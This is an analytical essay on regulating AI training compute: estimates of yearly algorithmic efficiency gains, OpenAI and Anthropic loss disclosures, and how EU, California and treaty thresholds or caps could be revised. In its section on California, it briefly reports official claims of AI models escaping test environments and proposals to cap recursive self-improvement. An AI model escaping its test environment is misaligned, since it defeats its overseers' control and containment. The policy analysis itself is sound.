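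Bomb designers also learned to use less material, but physics soon limited them, because a chain reaction dies out in too small a piece of metal, however good the design. If they had become three times as efficient every year after 1945, by 1951 they could have matched the Nagasaki bomb using about 8 grams of plutonium instead of 6.1 kilograms, and no inspector could have worked with a fixed limit. Training a model must also take some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows how far below current practice that minimum is. The IAEA's 8-kilogram figure was probably too high from the start, but one correction could have fixed it for decades, while a training cap would need a new correction every year or two.

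### Estimates of the yearly gain

The best-known estimate is by Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 published results on standard collections of text, for models from 2012 to 2023, and separated the effect of larger runs from the effect of better methods. Their starting point was a scaling law that treats the size of the model and the amount of data separately:

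L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues then let parameters and tokens become more effective over time. If parameters become n times as effective in a year and data d times as effective, a developer can reach the same loss with N/n parameters and D/d tokens. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the operations needed fall by a factor of n × d, which is g.

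"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. An earlier study of image recognition, using a similar method, found a halving time of nine months.

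Their data end in 2023, before reasoning models, and cover only how well a model predicts text. If a developer uses reinforcement learning to make the same pretrained model better at solving problems, this measure shows no gain. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much it can miss, using downloadable reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. With pretraining loss held fixed, scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as the trend for the best of these models, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Some of that improvement came from extra compute after pretraining rather than greater efficiency, but an estimate of g based only on loss is probably still too low for recent years.

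In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took an openly published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using at most 10^19 operations each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest of these sizes, six years of better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, which gives a g of roughly 1.9. These results cover only public methods and pretraining.

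Companies know more about their own methods but rarely publish what they know. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a natural way for them to calculate g. The company uses last year's scaling curve to work out how many operations last year's methods would have needed to match its new model, then divides that figure by the number the new model used. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold gains a year come from this calculation.

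*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the widest range for the yearly gain, from 3 to 60, citing Ho and colleagues' 2024 study and later work by Scher (2025) and Ho (2026). Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a cap. A high g makes a cap harder to maintain, so the upper figure does not help the case for MIRI's own proposal, but it does support the paper's argument that governments should act soon.

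| Source | Basis | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published models, 2012 to 2023 | About 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Patel and Han | Small runs with public data and methods, 2019 to 2025 | About 1.9 |
| Davidson | Rumours from AI companies | 10 |
| Barnett | Range across earlier studies | 3 to 60 |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. One that includes post-training will usually be higher than one for pretraining alone. The compute needed to match a capability also tends to fall faster than the compute needed to reach it first, because a company matching an existing model can copy published methods or train on that model's outputs. If a cap has kept everyone from training a dangerous model, there is none to copy, and the slower rate is the better guide. The faster rate applies once someone has trained one.

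Comparing single pairs of models can give absurd estimates of algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a tenth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, and DeepSeek reported better results on most tests. As a yearly rate, that would be a more than 300-fold gain in efficiency. But Meta had chosen a simpler design in which every parameter handles every token, although mixture-of-experts designs were already well known. Much of the gap therefore came from different design choices by two developers in the same year.

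### Gains that depend on the size of the run

The formula C × g^t assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is often untrue. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the idea in a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate, based on Ho and colleagues' work, that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. By testing individual innovations in small experiments and adding estimates from other papers, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, which researchers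 began to do around 2017. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so Gundlach and colleagues concluded that small models had improved much more slowly than people assumed.

This casts doubt on the most alarming entries in the first table. The figure of 10^22 operations at g = 10 is right only if savings measured on the largest runs also hold for runs a thousand times smaller. If they don't, small hidden runs are less dangerous than the calculation implies. A cap would also keep developers from reaching the scale at which some new methods help most.

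Davidson mainly asks whether AI could rapidly improve its own software with a fixed supply of chips, but a training cap would create a similar situation. In Davidson's invented example, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations, and 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about 3.3. If the company uses its new methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, the old methods would need only 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5. With these numbers, a tenfold gain under a fixed cap would take two and a half years instead of about 1.9. Davidson thinks the difference between the two gains is small if companies measure progress every few months, because their training runs do not grow much in that time.

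Gains from better data may follow the opposite pattern. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor material, and that the largest models do better with more text even if much of it is bad. If so, some of the gains for small models would remain available under any cap. A cap of 10^24 would not limit developers to such small models, though, since it is 100,000 times the compute used in Patel and Han's largest runs.

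### The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wants companies to use this measure in shared safety standards. The figures also give outsiders rare evidence of how quickly one leading developer's pretraining has improved.

To calculate a model's loss, a researcher gives it text it has not trained on and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code, on which GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, 2026, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*). For the latest models, the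 Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November (2026, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*).

OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, even though the differences between models look small when expressed as probabilities. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37 per cent chance, GPT-4 gave it 40 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it 47 per cent.

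Two days later, the evaluation group METR analysed the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitting two straight lines to the losses of 13 models and leaving out the unreleased one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the lines, and the Swedish news site Techkoll reports METR's range as roughly four to ten (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

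A sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls does not mean a sevenfold change in g, because larger runs also lower the loss and the chart does not show how much compute each model used. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training operations. Without that, outsiders cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger runs, and even the combined effect is hard to estimate. Under the scaling law L = E + a·C^(−b), with an illustrative exponent of b = 0.05, a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 requires about 30 times as much effective compute if E is zero, and about 700 times as much if E is 0.4. The public figures do not show which value of E is closer to the true one.

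One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply its accumulated improvements, and use far more chips, within a few months. On this account, the curve bends when OpenAI put its discoveries to use, though researchers may have made them at a steady rate. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.23 in four years. That averages nearly 0.06 a year, well above the earlier slope but only slightly more than a third of the later one.

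The bend could also be partly an artefact of measurement, a possibility raised by the philosopher Toby Ord and reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict one at a time, so an uncorrected change could make GPT-4o look worse than it was and hide some of the progress before 2026. It would not explain the steep fall afterwards if the later models split text the same way. OpenAI also admits that the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact, noting that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

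Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure on 4 December by publishing its own series in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Claude Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, and Anthropic's best internal model had 0.225 in November. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year over the first three years and 0.043 a year since then, so the rate roughly doubled. The two companies used different text, so their absolute losses are not comparable. METR also sees a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026, but the change is less distinct than at OpenAI, which METR suggests is partly because OpenAI's loss was so flat beforehand.

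The smaller change at Anthropic supports the idea that catching up explains a good part of OpenAI's sevenfold figure. A doubling is still a notable speed-up for a company whose loss had kept falling, although larger runs may account for some of it. Catching up would also be a problem for a treaty if a company can save up two years of improvements and apply them in one model, because the effective compute allowed under a cap could then jump instead of growing by a steady factor each year.

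Broader measures of capability show no matching bend in early 2026. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers expected one and suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that using them well can raise test scores even when the loss hardly changes. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and credits much of the improvement to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, though one of its four measures, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts each, showed none.

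Progress in g may therefore come in bursts from different parts of training. OpenAI expects another burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, cited by Patel and Han, argues that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. If AI systems do more of this work, a treaty's drafters cannot safely assume that the next five years will resemble the last five.

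### Leading models below 10^26

On the day that Anthropic published its losses, co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer. These models included ones that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, adds that McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong post, reports a clarification that the totals include post-training, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving out reinforcement learning.

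Any Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations used at most 2.6 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024. The difference in capability is far larger than a factor of 2.6 in compute could explain. When the US government chose the 10^26 threshold in 2023, it was well above the largest training runs of the day and was meant to identify the next generation of powerful models. Three years later, some of the most capable models in the world are below it. These models may fall outside California's definition of a frontier model even when their compute is counted correctly. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 on its own had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

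McCandlish said "most", which leaves room for exceptions, and gave no totals for individual models. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26 operations to train. Nesov guesses that the first version of Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. If so, matching that model today would still take about 10^26 operations, a hundred times MIRI's proposed cap.

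backslashN had worried that the news undermined proposals for international agreements, because these assume that inspectors can watch every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. A run of 10^26 operations would still keep about 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for a year at 40 per cent of full speed, which is hard to hide. After three years at g = 3, about 300 chips would be enough for the same result. Barnett describes the end of this process as a world in which a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, at which point limits on compute would probably stop working altogether.

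Anthropic also has an interest in how people read its figures. It has supported a lower legal threshold since June, and a reputation for efficient training could help it with investors. But according to IT之家, McCandlish said that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, and that a lower threshold might affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains more efficiently. A company trying to escape regulation would have had little reason to volunteer this information.

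### Whether larger runs make up for better methods

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that when methods improve, the leading companies use them to train even larger models, so the best models still tend to be the ones that took the most compute. Heim and Koessler's figure of fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest runs is consistent with this. With g = 3, the effective compute of those runs would grow twelvefold a year, and better methods would account for less than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

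The mathematics supports the reply for models of the same age. If every developer uses the same methods, the factor g^t is the same for all of them, so it cancels out in any comparison between two models. A run with ten times the compute also has ten times the effective compute, whatever g is. A regulator that only wants to know which of this year's models deserve a closer look can therefore rank them by compute without estimating algorithmic progress.

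Developers do not all use the same methods. If one is ten times as efficient as another, ranking their models by training compute can give the wrong order of capability whenever the totals differ by less than a factor of ten. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are an example. The same can happen within one company. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely spent less compute on GPT-5 than on its predecessor, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the newer and better model.

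Epoch AI expected this to be an exception, and Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Kaplan is less sure that size will keep mattering. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right, the reply would fail even for the regulator's list of this year's leading models, because the largest runs would no longer produce the best models.

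For now, a trigger aimed at the most advanced models can still work despite considerable gains in algorithmic efficiency. If it misses one efficient model, the authorities can designate that model separately, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. The leading models of 2026 will look ordinary in 2029, and the trigger will no longer need to cover them, as long as someone updates the number to keep up with the largest training runs.

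Reinvestment does not help a cap aimed at a fixed danger. Developers that obey the cap cannot put the compute they save into larger runs, which are illegal. They can use better methods only to train a more capable model with the same number of operations. At g = 3, the best lawful model under a cap of 10^24 operations has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^25 after three years.

A given capability may become less dangerous over time. Hospitals could stockpile treatments and software companies could repair the flaws that a model would exploit, so a capability that was catastrophic in one year might be manageable a few years later. To keep a cap safe, though, such defences would have to improve as quickly as training methods do, in every country where someone could train the model. That seems possible for some dangers. But Barnett counts the ability to automate AI research and help build more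 dangerous successors as catastrophically dangerous in its own right, and it is hard to say what would defend against it.

A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. Researchers could no longer test ideas in the largest runs, so they would probably miss improvements that only help at that scale, and companies might invest less in a product they could not scale up. But improving methods would be the only lawful way left to make a better model through training, and much of that work needs little compute. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations in any run, which one A100 can perform in about nine hours at full speed. Barnett considers further algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and expects that governments would need some limits on research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months.

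## Changing the number: which way, by whom and how fast

A threshold whose meaning drifts can still work if someone keeps adjusting it. By late 2026 many people wanted to change the compute thresholds in European and American law, but they disagreed about whether to raise or lower them.

### Up or down

The argument for a higher threshold is mostly about workload. When negotiators agreed on the EU's figure of 10^25 operations in late 2023, only a few models exceeded it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to about 2,000. That range is too wide to help much with planning, but even a few hundred models would overwhelm an office that has to assess each one. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably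 pass the threshold in the coming months.

Many of these models are far behind the leading ones. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of compute and will stay above the threshold however ordinary it becomes. Erben and colleagues therefore advised the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 so that its staff could focus on a manageable number of leading models.

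The argument for a lower threshold is that better algorithms have made highly capable models possible with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, according to IT之家, but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) bases the lower figure on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. The company adds that the necessary compute may fall over time, and that governments may then need a threshold based on capabilities.

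David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument, which he repeated on 30 November. Leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times as many, so the rules would reach developers of much weaker systems. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so the rules might protect large companies from competition.

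This objection is weaker against Anthropic's framework than against a compute threshold alone, because the framework covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs describing the October draft bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. A law that keeps the financial test will exempt most small firms. Sacks's earlier warning about the draft's eventual reach is stronger. The framework adjusts its revenue figure only for inflation, so more companies will pass it as the industry grows.

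Sacks's figure of 10^27 is also compatible with Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. Sacks is describing the largest training runs, while Anthropic is describing models that were among the most capable, and these used to be nearly the same group.

Most of the dispute is about what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues ask the Commission whether it wants to learn about new kinds of model as they first appear or to cover every model that reaches a certain level of capability. For the first aim, the threshold should rise with the size of the largest runs, and for the second it should fall as methods improve. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and both kinds of threshold start at 10^25, then after one year the first would be 4 × 10^25 and the second about 3.3 × 10^24.

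| Years later | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest runs | Threshold that holds capability constant | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 144 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1,728 |

After three years, an unchanged threshold of 10^25 would be 64 times too low for monitoring the largest runs and 27 times too high for covering a fixed capability, so no compromise figure would serve both purposes.

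The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and California's definition is meant to apply to models at the frontier. Both definitions seem to favour raising the thresholds as the largest training runs grow. Doing so would keep regulators' workload down, but it would no longer guarantee that they see the best models. If the Commission had raised its threshold to 10^26 in 2025, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, would have escaped the presumption of systemic risk.

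Erben and colleagues had described this danger in general terms. If efficiency gains outpaced the growth in training compute, they wrote, the threshold would have to come down. They thought in 2025 that compute was still growing faster, though they stressed how uncertain the measurements were. They were reluctant to recommend reductions because a lower threshold covers old models along with efficient new ones. A threshold of 3 × 10^24, for example, would cover DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model. The regulator could exempt models developed before a certain date, but that would complicate the rule. Erben and colleagues would rather use other regulatory tools and lower the number only as a last resort.

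The direction of change is clearer for a cap on training. The cap is meant to keep anyone from building a model of a certain power, so the number has to fall whenever training methods improve. Existing models are no obstacle, because a lower cap would prohibit only new training runs. Governments might still raise a cap if they found they had been too cautious, or if society had become better at defending itself. Any trigger in the same treaty would have to come down with the cap, because it would be there to alert inspectors to runs approaching the forbidden size.

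### The European Union's unused power

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the number, but better hardware is usually a reason to raise it because it brings more developers above the threshold.

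The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power that the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) have given it. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts chosen by the member states, adopts the act and notifies both institutions. Each institution then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. If neither objects, the new number takes effect, and no national parliament has to ratify it. Parliament and the Council cannot rewrite the act, but either can withdraw the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

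This procedure would be very quick for a treaty, but the Commission has left the number unchanged. According to Bertuzzi, as of 9 April 2026 it had not committed to an update, although experts and some EU governments had urged one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted that July, amended the AI Act in many places, but the consolidated text of Article 51 from that month still has 10^25. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the changes as targeted and notes that they left the Act's core obligations intact. The changes postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and gave the Commission's AI Office more power. Lawmakers needed only about nine months to pass them, so slow lawmaking does not explain why the number stayed the same.

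Bertuzzi presents the delay as a test of how the Commission will balance adaptability against legal predictability. Developers have reason to care about predictability because a training run typically takes two to six months, and a company's duties could change partway through a run it had planned under the old number. Disagreement about whether to raise or lower the number probably also makes inaction more attractive. Supporters of a higher number have to explain why efficient new models should be exempt, while those who want a lower one have to say who will assess all the extra models.

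The Commission can also wait because errors in either direction can be corrected. Providers can contest the presumption, and officials can designate smaller models. When designating a model, officials can consider its scores on capability tests and how widely people use it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this power to designate smaller models with the American bills.

However, the Commission designates models one at a time, and it has to know about a model before it can designate it. The threshold is useful because it prompts developers to report large runs early. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report a run once they have committed the computing resources, which is usually no more than two weeks before training starts. If an efficient model stays below 10^25, officials may first learn how capable it is when the public does. That delay is tolerable for testing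 and reporting duties, but a cap would come too late, because the developer would already have trained the model that the cap was supposed to prevent.

### California's review without the power to act

California, by contrast, sets a date for reviewing the number but gives no official the power to change it. The California Department of Technology must make recommendations on the definitions of frontier models and frontier developers every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. It must consult academics, industry, developers of open models and government bodies. If a federal law or regulation defines these terms, the department must follow that definition as far as it fits the purposes of the state law. The department reports to the Legislature, and only a new statute can change the 10^26 figure.

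Earlier drafts went further. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill, that would have let a state office update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The text in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* gave such powers to the Government Operations Agency. If the agency had adopted no regulation by 2027, the statutory definition would have stayed in force until it did.

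An earlier version of SB 53 was also more flexible than the final one, and would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill's author removed this power, among other provisions, to address opponents' concerns, and the annual report replaced it. Companies that dislike a threshold may dislike the prospect of an official changing it even more. Governments negotiating a treaty would probably feel the same way about an international body changing the treaty's threshold, and they would have more at stake.

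People also read the review clause differently. A law firm's note, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), treats it as a way to keep the law from covering more and more developers as computing becomes cheaper, which implies a higher number or a narrower definition. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from a libertarian think tank, similarly says the law's value depends on whether California keeps its definition of the frontier up to date. After Anthropic's disclosure, the same clause could justify a lower number.

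The timetable may also make it hard for the department to keep up with new developments. For its first review, it accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026. Anthropic disclosed the compute behind its models on 4 December, four weeks before the report was due. The department can still consider the disclosure, but it came too late for commenters to address. If the Legislature passes a bill in 2027, the new number will ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the comment period closed. A bill can take effect sooner if two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent.

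California has meanwhile begun to consider stronger powers. On 18 November 2026 the governor's office published recommendations from a separate review advised by a group of outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. The governor's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments, and such incidents can evidently change what politicians are willing to delegate. The proposals are not yet law, but they would give officials far more discretion than the power over a definition that SB 53's author gave up a year earlier.

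### Who would change a treaty's number

MIRI's draft agreement would let the international body that administers it change the thresholds, so that governments would not have to negotiate a new treaty each time methods improved. This is the right general approach for a number that has to change every year or two, and the Montreal Protocol's adjustments are a working precedent. How well the approach worked would depend heavily on the voting rule.

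If every member had a veto, a country could block any reduction that hurt its own developers. If a majority could decide, the United States or China might be outvoted on an industry it regards as vital to its security, and would probably refuse to join. A rule that required both countries and a majority of the others to agree would be easier to accept, but it would let either of the two block any change. Because a fixed cap becomes looser every year, a government that wanted more capable models could get them by withholding its agreement.

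Temporary reductions would avoid part of this problem. The administering body could lower the cap as soon as it learned of a breakthrough, and the old number would return after a set period unless the members confirmed the new one. Erben and colleagues mention similar emergency adjustments for domestic regulators, along with minimum intervals between ordinary changes to give companies some stability. The members would still have to vote eventually, but the lower cap would apply while they debated.

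Somebody also has to prepare the evidence. Erben and colleagues recommend twice-yearly reviews of how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models have become, and whether algorithms have become more efficient. In the same study, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent body, because its staff would build up expertise that a committee meeting every few months would not. They also suggest publishing a projected range for future thresholds so that developers can plan. The two arrangements could easily be combined, with permanent staff following the research and governments having to respond to their findings on fixed dates.

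### What delay costs

Any procedure for changing the cap takes time, and training methods improve while it runs. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, and a new cap takes effect L years after the date of the evidence behind it, the cap will allow g^L times the effective compute its drafters intended.

| Procedure | Lag | Excess at g = 3 | Excess at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
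| EU delegated act, from notification to the end of the objection period | 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| The same, with the objection period extended | 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary EU legislation at the speed of the 2026 amendments | 9 months | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| California, from the close of comments to a new law in force | 19 months | 5.7 | 38 |
| A treaty amendment that takes two years to ratify | 2 years | 9 | 100 |

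The European figures make the Union look faster than it is, because they leave out the time officials need to gather evidence and agree on a proposal. A formal treaty amendment that many national parliaments have to ratify would also probably take longer than two years.

The gap keeps growing after a new number takes effect, until the next revision does. If revisions take effect P years apart, the gap reaches a factor of g^(L+P) just before each change. With a lag of six months and a revision every year, this factor is about 5 at g = 3 and about 32 at g = 10. With a revision every six months, it falls to 3 and 10. Negotiators who want a cap to hold throughout the cycle should set each new number below the danger level by at least this factor.

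This is fairly encouraging for a treaty with a good revision rule. A cap that the members revise regularly needs only enough margin to last until the next change. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations with the methods in use when officials gather their evidence, and the members set the cap a hundred times lower. Even at g = 10, yearly revisions with a six-month lag would keep the best lawful model below the danger level by a factor of three. At g = 60, the top of the range in Barnett's survey, the excess would reach about 465, and the margin would run out before the cap's first year ended.

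Delay matters less for a trigger that follows the leading models. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold two years out of date is 16 times too low. Regulators then have too many models to review and developers have too much paperwork, but the most compute-intensive models are still covered.

### Letting a formula decide

A formula could shorten the delay by changing the number without a vote. Erben and colleagues consider a threshold that stays one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. It would rise as companies built bigger models, without the regulator having to argue for an increase.

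They also see serious drawbacks. Developers would find it hard to plan, because a rival's training run could change their legal position. Companies could also try to influence the number by choosing what to disclose. If the largest known run is 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26 and covers a model that took 2 × 10^26. Its developer would welcome news of a run of 3 × 10^27, since the threshold would then rise to 3 × 10^26 and would no longer cover the model. Using the general trend in large runs instead of the largest run would make selective disclosure less effective, but it would not solve the problem that most laboratories keep their training compute secret.

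Their main objection is that the formula ignores algorithmic efficiency. With Sacks's estimate of 10^27 for leading models, the formula would have produced a threshold of about 10^26 in late 2026. This is the same as California's current threshold, and most of that year's Claude models are below it.

The formula makes no sense for a cap. If nobody may train above 10^24 operations, the largest lawful run is at most 10^24, so the next cap would be at most 10^23 and the one after that at most 10^22. If the formula also counted unlawful runs, anyone who broke the treaty would raise the limit for everyone.

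A schedule of reductions suits a cap better. The treaty could divide the number by three every year to match an expected tripling of efficiency. If efficiency does triple, the best lawful model stays equally capable. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the allowed effective compute still rises by a factor of 3.3 a year, or 37 over three years, far less than the thousandfold rise under a fixed cap. If efficiency only doubles each year, the allowed effective compute falls to about 30 per cent of its original level in three years, and the cap becomes stricter than intended.

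Legislators already use automatic adjustment where they have a reliable index. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures each year with inflation, which statisticians publish and nobody has to negotiate. Algorithmic efficiency has no such index, and published estimates of the yearly gain range from a factor of about 2 to 60. Erben and colleagues ask whether enforcement authorities could pay for their own ablation studies, which remove one improvement at a time to measure its contribution, but warn that these are prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Smaller experiments would miss the gains that appear only in large runs.

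A schedule could still be useful as a default, with the cap falling by a fixed factor every year unless the members voted to pause or soften the cut. Governments that wanted a looser limit would then have to make their case, whereas under an ordinary amendment rule they only have to say no. The IAEA's member states have been able to keep the figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium for decades by doing nothing. If the schedule proved too slow, however, the members would have to vote to speed it up, and they would face the usual obstacles to an amendment.

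### A cap that keeps tightening

Governments might accept steady reductions if they thought of them as a freeze. When the cap falls at the same rate as efficiency rises, the best model anyone can lawfully train is as capable as it was the year before. Nobody loses an ability they already had, and people can go on using models trained before the treaty. Countries give up further improvement through training, but they already gave that up when they accepted the cap.

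The reductions would feel less neutral to the people subject to them, because each one would affect smaller training runs and therefore more organisations. A cap of 10^24 operations mainly constrains well-funded companies. A cap of 10^22 would also cover university groups and small firms, many of which would never have tried to build anything dangerous. Erben and colleagues raise the same worry about a low European threshold, which would impose only paperwork. Computer makers put similar pressure on export officials in the 1990s, and the export limits only rose.

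The reductions would also affect countries unequally. Suppose American developers find a way to train three times as efficiently and keep it secret. If the treaty body divides the cap by three, the best legal American model stays as capable as before, but developers elsewhere have only a third of the effective compute they had. Their governments could reasonably demand the new method in return for their votes. Sharing it would make the reduction fair, but it would also give the method to anyone training in secret. backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, which would have made algorithmic progress public and relied on monitoring chips to prevent its misuse. Such monitoring gets harder as training requires fewer chips.

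The treaty body would in any case need to know about the method to have evidence for the reduction. Companies already hesitate to disclose even rough totals for training compute, and under a treaty, a developer that reported a breakthrough would be making the case for a tighter limit on itself. Member countries could require disclosure and keep the details confidential, but they would have to trust the body's staff, some of whom would come from rival countries.

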